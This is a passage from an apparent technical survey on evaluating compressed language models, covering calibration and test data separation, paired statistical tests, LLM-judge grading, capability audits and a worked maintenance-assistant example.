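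The other remedy would be a theorem that limits how much the proxy's internal computations can differ from the original's when it reconstructs the original to a given accuracy. The survey offers no such theorem. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) calculates bounds for models that run on an autoencoder's reconstruction instead of their real activations. The bounds are generally tighter at later layers, possibly because early layers have worse reconstructions or because small errors there grow as they pass through the rest of the model.

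One reply is that an incomplete explanation can still be useful, as long as researchers say where it applies. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a proxy that matches the original model exactly on a single prompt, because it adds a correction for everything its features miss. The proxy also copies the original's attention weights, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to some words and not others. Within those limits, it can help a developer find out why the model gave a wrong answer. Barez and colleagues report the view that partial understanding, combined with good behavioural safeguards, may be enough for ordinary AI services, though they make an exception for high-stakes uses.

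This reply is convincing for explanations of behaviour that researchers have observed. For example, the simplified bracket model helps explain some of the original's mistakes at the depths it was trained on, even though it fails on deeper strings. The reply is much less help with a claim that a model will never deceive its users, because that claim has to hold in situations nobody has tested, where a partial explanation may not apply.

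## How to design an evaluation for a compressed model

No evaluation can cover every input, so a developer has to decide which changes in behaviour would matter before seeing the results, and then look for those changes. A developer who already knows that a build lost 1.8 points will be tempted to call a loss of 2 points immaterial.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Identify the exact build. Record the file's hash (a short code that changes if any byte changes), the compression method and settings, the calibration data, the precision of the weights and activations, the prompt template, and the serving software with its version. Without this record, nobody can tell later which model the results describe. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) compares five serving frameworks at the same precision. One of them, Ollama, needs its own file format, and the conversion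 may alter the numbers slightly. Companies also have reasons to change software after testing. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), llama.cpp took over four times as long as vLLM, another serving program, to produce its first token with two of the models. A company that switches for speed should rerun at least part of its evaluation.

2. List the behaviours that matter in use. Records of real use and complaints are better sources than a list of popular benchmarks. *ACE-Compression* sorts its ten benchmarks into four groups: following procedures and constraints, knowledge and truthfulness, social understanding, and staying in character. This is a useful starting point, but none of the ten tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

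3. Fix a limit for each behaviour. For most behaviours this is an equivalence margin. Severe failures need an absolute limit, because matching an original that gives dangerous advice isn't good enough. If only losses matter, the developer can drop the test that rules out gains, which cuts the number of items by 28% for the same 80% chance of passing.

4. Choose the items, with extra ones where damage is likely. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, applied four kinds of random damage and three compression methods to eight chat models. Short-answer tasks failed earlier if the original had only slightly preferred the right answer, if the answer was rare in ordinary text, or if the model had to write it in an exact format.

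5. Run the original and the build on the same items with the same settings, and run the original twice. The second run shows how many answers change without any compression. When Kaplan sampled an unmodified model twice, the two attempts had the same outcome on only 31 of 40 hard problems. A build that disagreed with the original on 9 of those 40 would therefore be no less consistent than the original itself.

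6. Publish the result for every item. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* proposes a five-line standard: declare a margin, run the paired test, report churn beside the net change, state how many items the test needed and had, and release the item-level outputs. Publishing the questions would spoil them for the next release, so the developer can publish numbered results first and the text once the items retire.

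### Three separate data sets

The developer needs three separate datasets: calibration data for compressing the model, selection data for comparing builds and picking one, and test data for evaluating only the chosen build. One dataset can't serve all three purposes because each use fits the build a little more closely to that data.

Published papers often calibrate and test on text from the same source. *RAMP* (2026), which presents a way of choosing a precision for each layer, calibrates on the training part of WikiText-2 and measures perplexity on the test part. *QAM-W* (2026) does the same for its own method and four rivals. Both parts come from Wikipedia, so the scores probably understate how much compression harms the models on other text. A comparison may still rank the methods fairly if all of them were calibrated this way.

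*LoopQuant* (2026) measured this advantage on two small models with 4-bit weights and activations. It calibrated each model on either WikiText-2 or web pages from C4, then tested it on both.

| Model | Test text | Perplexity, calibrated on the other source | Perplexity, calibrated on the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | WikiText-2 | 10.57 | 9.86 |
| Ouro-1.4B | C4 | 14.00 | 11.86 |
| Ouro-2.6B | WikiText-2 | 9.41 | 8.27 |
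| Ouro-2.6B | C4 | 12.24 | 10.15 |

Calibrating on text from the same source as the test text lowered perplexity by 7% to 17%, while accuracy on other tasks stayed relatively stable. The effect can be larger at lower precision. In *WaterSIC* (2026), a 2-bit Llama-3.2-1B calibrated on WikiText-2 had a C4 perplexity of about 23.6, even after further training on broader web text. Calibrating on the broader text from the start gave about 17.5.

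Stable results across calibration samples do not rule out a bias towards text from the calibration source. *TWLA* (2026) reports that perplexity varied by less than 1% when it changed the size and random choice of a WikiText-2 sample, but also that calibrating on each source improved perplexity on that source's test text. Adding other test sets is a better check. *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) calibrated on WikiText-2, then added two other texts to check whether its main result was too favourable. Perplexity rose by 37% on WikiText-2, 46% on C4 and 30% on PTB, so the WikiText-2 figure understated the increase on C4 and overstated it on PTB.

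The data used to choose a compressed model should resemble the job the model will do. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compressed models for financial work. WikiText perplexity ranked the compression methods correctly for classifying text but wrongly for answering questions about numbers. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on those questions. A bank that used perplexity to choose a compressed model for reading accounts could have chosen the wrong one.

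### Keeping the final test unseen

A final test loses its value as developers reuse it, even if nobody reads the questions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives the example of Kaggle, which runs data analysis competitions. Competitors submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a hidden test set. At the end, Kaggle scores the best entries on an unused set, and the comparison often shows that competitors had fitted their models to the first set.

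*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a way to reuse a hidden dataset while limiting what each answer reveals about it. An algorithm compares the same measurement on the visible and hidden data. If the two values are close, it confirms only that they agree, which is a single bit of information. For a compressed model, someone outside the compression team could hold the final test and report only whether the build passed.

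Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false pass. If each unacceptable build has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten independent builds passes is about 40%. Dividing the 5% risk among ten planned attempts keeps the total risk at or below 5%, but each attempt then needs about 1.9 times as many items. It may take less work to write a large pool of items at the start, draw a fresh set for each release, and retire the items after use.

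### The layers of a test suite

| Layer | What to run | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Distance screen | KL divergence or total variation on text from real use | A corrupted or badly damaged build |
| Paired benchmarks | Exams, mathematics and code, compared item by item | A broad loss of ability, or gains that hide losses |
| Subgroups and languages | Results split by language, user group and rarity of the answer | A large loss in a small part of the test |
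| Produced answers | Answers that the model writes, scored strictly and leniently | Answers that the model can recognise but no longer writes, or writes in the wrong format |
| Long tasks with tools | Whole jobs with many steps | Small errors that add up |
| Safety behaviours | Harmful, borderline and harmless requests, and open-ended prompts | Weaker refusals, needless refusals, new stereotypes |
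| Unfamiliar inputs | Longer, more complicated or oddly formatted inputs | Abilities that survive only on familiar text |

The distance screen takes little compute but can badly understate particular losses. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found that perplexity, used as a screen, usually identified the better of two methods. However, in settings where perplexity had risen by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, models kept 96% of their ability to continue a repeated pattern but only 55% of their ability to retrieve information. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define. This damage differed twelvefold between models with the same perplexity signal.

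Distance measures also treat every changed token alike. In Kaplan's tests of a 3-bit model, the predictions differed from the original model's more in English prose than on hard problems, but answer quality fell less in prose, by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale compared with 1.11. In an earlier experiment, replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23% of the time, compared with 3% for a punctuation mark.

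A developer should group factual questions by how rare their answers are, because Wang and Bagci found that facts with rare answers disappeared first under every kind of damage. This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that compression spares obscure facts. Wang and Bagci give two reasons for the disagreement. The first is that Wu and colleagues grouped facts by how well known the subject of the question was, when survival depends on how common the answer is. In questions about capital cities, how often the capital appeared in a large text collection predicted survival even among equally common countries, but the country's frequency did not predict survival among equally common capitals. This explanation is plausible, though it rests mainly on one kind of question. The second reason, that the earlier study included questions the original model couldn't answer, is weaker, because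 one of Wu and colleagues' measures covered only questions that model had answered correctly.

For answers the model generates, the developer should separate wrong content from wrong format. When Wang and Bagci damaged models that call other software, 68% of the new errors were format failures, and in 77% of those the model had named the right function with the right inputs. The developer should also correct scores for chance before comparing them. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 70% to 55%, the model keeps 79% of its raw score but only two-thirds of its lead over guessing, since (55 − 25)/(70 − 25) is 0.67. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which tasks suffer most, and nine shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one answer format.

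Short-answer tasks can't replace long tasks in an evaluation. The order in which short-answer tasks failed was fairly stable, but only 10 of 16 combinations of model and long task kept their expected place. Safety tests should include many borderline requests because, if Ferrara's account is right, those are where refusals are most likely to disappear first. To test unfamiliar inputs, a developer can make real items harder, for example by adding irrelevant documents or putting one condition inside another.

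### Grading with a noisy judge

Many answers can't be marked simply right or wrong, so developers often ask another language model to grade them. The grades are noisy, and a small difference in grades could come from the judge, the random sampling of answers or a software fault. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* has the most careful method among the studies here for telling these causes apart.

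Kaplan used 220 prompts covering English prose, Chinese prose, code, arithmetic and hard problems. For each prompt, the original model wrote two answers and each altered model wrote one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated every answer from 1 to 7 without knowing which model wrote it. The score for prompt *i* is

$$s_i = r_i^{\text{build}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_i^{(1)} + r_i^{(2)}\right),$$

where *r*⁽¹⁾ and *r*⁽²⁾ are the ratings of the original's two answers. If each rating has a random variance of σ², a comparison with one original answer has a variance of 2σ², and a comparison with the average of two has 1.5σ². The second answer therefore cuts the number of prompts needed by about a quarter, and the same pair of answers serves for every build.

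The two original answers can also be used to check the measurement. They come from the same model, so their average difference should be zero whatever biases the judge has. For Qwen2.5-7B it was −0.05, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to +0.08.

Speculative decoding can also be used to test the software. A 4-bit model drafts text and the original model checks it. With strict acceptance rules, this in theory leaves the distribution of the original model's answers unchanged, so any difference in quality points to a fault in the implementation. This check exposed two faults during development. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was −0.14, slightly but significantly below zero, and Kaplan could not find the cause.

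An evaluation that correctly finds no loss when there is none might still miss real damage, so Kaplan included two models altered to skip layers. Earlier tests had measured their losses at 0.59 and 1.05 points. The new evaluation measured 1.07 and 1.67, which are in the right order but much larger. Kaplan attributes the gap to random sampling and harder prompts. These controls show that the judge can detect serious damage, but that the size of the measured loss depends on the prompts.

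Most of the noise in the scores came from variation in the models' answers. Rating the same text again moved the score by about 0.26 points, while a new answer from the same model moved it by 0.94. Adding prompts would therefore help much more than improving the judge, which would make little difference. With a standard deviation of 0.84, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.84/√*n* on each side, which is 0.11 points for 220 prompts and 0.20 for 70.

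The 4-bit Qwen build scored +0.01 overall, well inside the margin of 0.3 points. But the data don't fully support Kaplan's conclusion that 4-bit models were indistinguishable from the originals in every subject. On hard problems, the interval for Qwen ran from −0.12 to +0.59, which is too wide to establish equivalence. Given the spread implied by that interval, Kaplan would have needed about 90 prompts, rather than 40, for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.3 points.

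A judge also can't measure improvement or small losses when answers already get top marks. Every arithmetic answer from the original Qwen model scored 7, the top mark, so Kaplan checked the numbers separately. Developers should do the same whenever a question has a definite answer, and add tests for behaviours that a general quality rating may miss, such as stereotyping.

### Capability audits in both directions

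An auditor has to check whether abilities that seem to be missing, useful or dangerous, are really gone. Ordinary prompting can be misleading because a model may not show everything it can do.

The easiest way to test whether a compressed model still has an answer it failed to give is to change the prompt or take several samples. The auditor can offer answer options, add a worked example or ask in another format. The original model should go through the same steps, since extra attempts help any model. Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question that a pruned model had first got wrong. At least one answer was right for about 31% of these questions, compared with 20% for questions the original had first got wrong. That difference supports their view that answers often survive pruning. However, the recovery rate was 59% in Swahili and only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, where pruning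 may have removed more of the knowledge.

Multiple-choice options can help a model just by showing what kind of answer the question needs. Wen and colleagues tested this by removing the right answer from the original lists of options. The model's accuracy fell from 46.9% to 42.2% with these lists but rose to 75.8% when the lists included the right answer, so the answer format alone did not explain the gain.

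If prompting fails, brief retraining may bring an ability back. *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression* (2026) shows two compressed models that repeated themselves until a little general training restored fluent explanations. The examples were selected, but the training did not teach the tasks directly. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) retrained a heavily compressed model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 89.8%. The original model scored only about 4 points higher after the same training.

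That experiment shows that the compressed model could still learn the task, not that it had kept the ability. To test for retained knowledge, the auditor should train on some facts and test on others. Examples about the capital of France may teach a model how to answer, but they can't teach it the capital of Mongolia.

The auditor should test for dangerous abilities just as thoroughly even if the compressed model refuses every harmful request. A refusal rate measures how often the model declines, and is weak evidence of what it could do if it complied. Anyone with a copy of an open model can retrain it to stop refusing, so the auditor should test a version without refusals, allow several attempts, provide worked examples, and record the best result from any method. Using harmless tasks that need the same skills makes the test itself less risky.

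Rounding could restore knowledge that a developer had tried to remove. Suppose further training moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.33 to suppress a dangerous fact. If the nearest 4-bit level to both values is 0.333, rounding erases the change. Whether the fact comes back depends on many weights together, so a developer who relied on such training should repeat the original model's tests on the compressed model.

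### A worked case: an assistant that follows procedures

Suppose a company gives its maintenance engineers an assistant with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits so that it runs on a laptop. An engineer asks about a machine, the software adds the written procedure to the prompt, and the assistant lists the steps. The company records the build and its software, then sets these limits.

| Behaviour | Limit | Test |
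|---|---|---|
| Adds no step from elsewhere | Fails in under 1% of answers | 300 different procedures, no failures |
| Lists every step in order, in a format the software can read | At most 3 points worse than the original | The same 300 procedures |
| Calculates quantities correctly | At most 2 points worse than the original | GSM8K, all 1,319 test items |
| Refuses to skip a safety lock | Fails in under 1% of requests | 300 different requests, no failures |

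The first and last limits come from a calculation about rare failures. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01 .$$

No failures in 300 trials excludes a failure rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. This is a demanding test, since even a build with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time. The company could allow one failure, but would then need 473 trials to exclude the same rate.

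The trials also have to be independent. The 144 comparisons per build in Kennedy and Kennedy's test came from only 24 procedures. If a build tends to fail on every version of a difficult procedure, those results are closer to 24 independent trials. No failures in 24 trials would rule out only failure rates above about 12%, so the company needs 300 different procedures, not multiple versions of a few. It also needs a separate set of 300 for engineers who write in Spanish, because a fifth of the main set would be just 60 items, enough to rule out only failure rates above about 5%.

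Each test prompt can follow Kennedy and Kennedy's design, with a distracting procedure and a conditional step. The scorer counts missing steps, steps in the wrong order, wrong conditional steps and steps from the other procedure. A person should read any line that matches no known step. Kennedy and Kennedy also required the original model to do well before they drew conclusions from a test. If the original model often mixes up the two procedures, compression didn't cause that problem.

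The company should expect a carefully made 4-bit build to pass, because moderate quantization added no steps in Kennedy and Kennedy's tests. But they mention an earlier mixture-of-experts build, outside their controlled experiments, that answered questions well but failed on procedures. Their weight-based screen won't show whether the company's build will pass, because they don't claim it can tell one quantized build from another.

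For the calculations, a 2-point margin on GSM8K requires about 1,184 items if churn is near 7.7%, the median in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. GSM8K has 1,319 items, which is enough if the company only needs to rule out a loss. Ruling out a gain as well would require about 1,640 items, and a 1-point margin would require about 4,700. If churn is as high as in the worst quarter of published comparisons, the 2-point margin requires over 3,000 items, so the company should measure churn on selection data before committing to a margin.

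Suppose the build then loses 45 answers and gains 38. Its churn is 83/1,319, or 6.3%, and its accuracy falls by 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.7. The 95% lower limit is a loss of about 1.7 points, so the build passes with a 2-point margin but would have failed with a 1-point margin. The same calculation applies to the 3-point margin for listing steps, where 300 procedures are enough if churn stays below about 4%.

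If the compressed model leaves out steps, the engineers can audit it next by putting only one procedure in the prompt or adding a worked example. If the model then includes the missing steps, a better prompt may be enough, though the company has to repeat the final test with new items. If the steps are still missing, the company should try 8-bit quantization or another compression method.

### Where to start on a small budget

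Few teams can run every layer. This order is a judgement about which tests are likely to change a decision at the lowest cost.

1. The distance screen takes minutes and can stop work on a broken build.
2. Produced answers on the real task come next, because they are closest to what users need. About 70 prompts with a judge can reveal a large loss.
3. Safety behaviours follow, starting with the failures that could do most harm.
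4. Long tasks with tools matter most for agents, and for an agent they should move up to second place.
5. Subgroup and language tests should start with the groups that use the model most and the ones that errors would hurt most.
6. Unfamiliar inputs are harder to design, but a few dozen may expose an obvious weakness.
7. Public benchmarks can come last if someone has already published item-level results for the same file.

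Wang and Bagci's method can help evaluators choose which abilities to test with more items. They measured a compressed model on four simple tasks and used the pattern of losses in other model families to predict its accuracy on twelve more. The typical error was about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 when they assumed that every ability declined equally. The predictions are far too imprecise to check a 2-point margin, and most of the compression they tested did more damage than careful 4-bit rounding does.

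### When the test suite becomes the target

Goodhart's law seems to apply to this procedure too. Once a test suite is public, developers can calibrate on it, retrain on it or keep making builds until one passes. Publishing better tests might then only change which behaviours go unmeasured.

Publishing fixed test questions lets developers tune a build to them, but publishing only the test method carries much less of this risk. A developer can announce that the final test will contain 300 maintenance procedures, and how it will score them, without releasing the procedures. Anyone who improves a build by practising on other maintenance procedures has probably improved what users want. The build may instead learn the template, for instance that the conditional step always comes last. Using new authors and layouts for each release makes learning the template less useful.

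Comparing scores on published and fresh private items can also reveal whether a compressed model was fitted to the published set. If the model matches its original on the published items but falls 4 points behind it on private ones of the same kind and difficulty, someone has probably done this, and the private score is the better estimate of the model's ability.

This protection costs money because somebody has to keep writing new items. Automatic monitoring can't replace these items yet. Wang and Bagci tried to detect lost knowledge from signals that need no answer key, and none predicted the loss well across models. The damaged models still gave fluent answers in the requested form, so a company needs some questions with known answers even after release.
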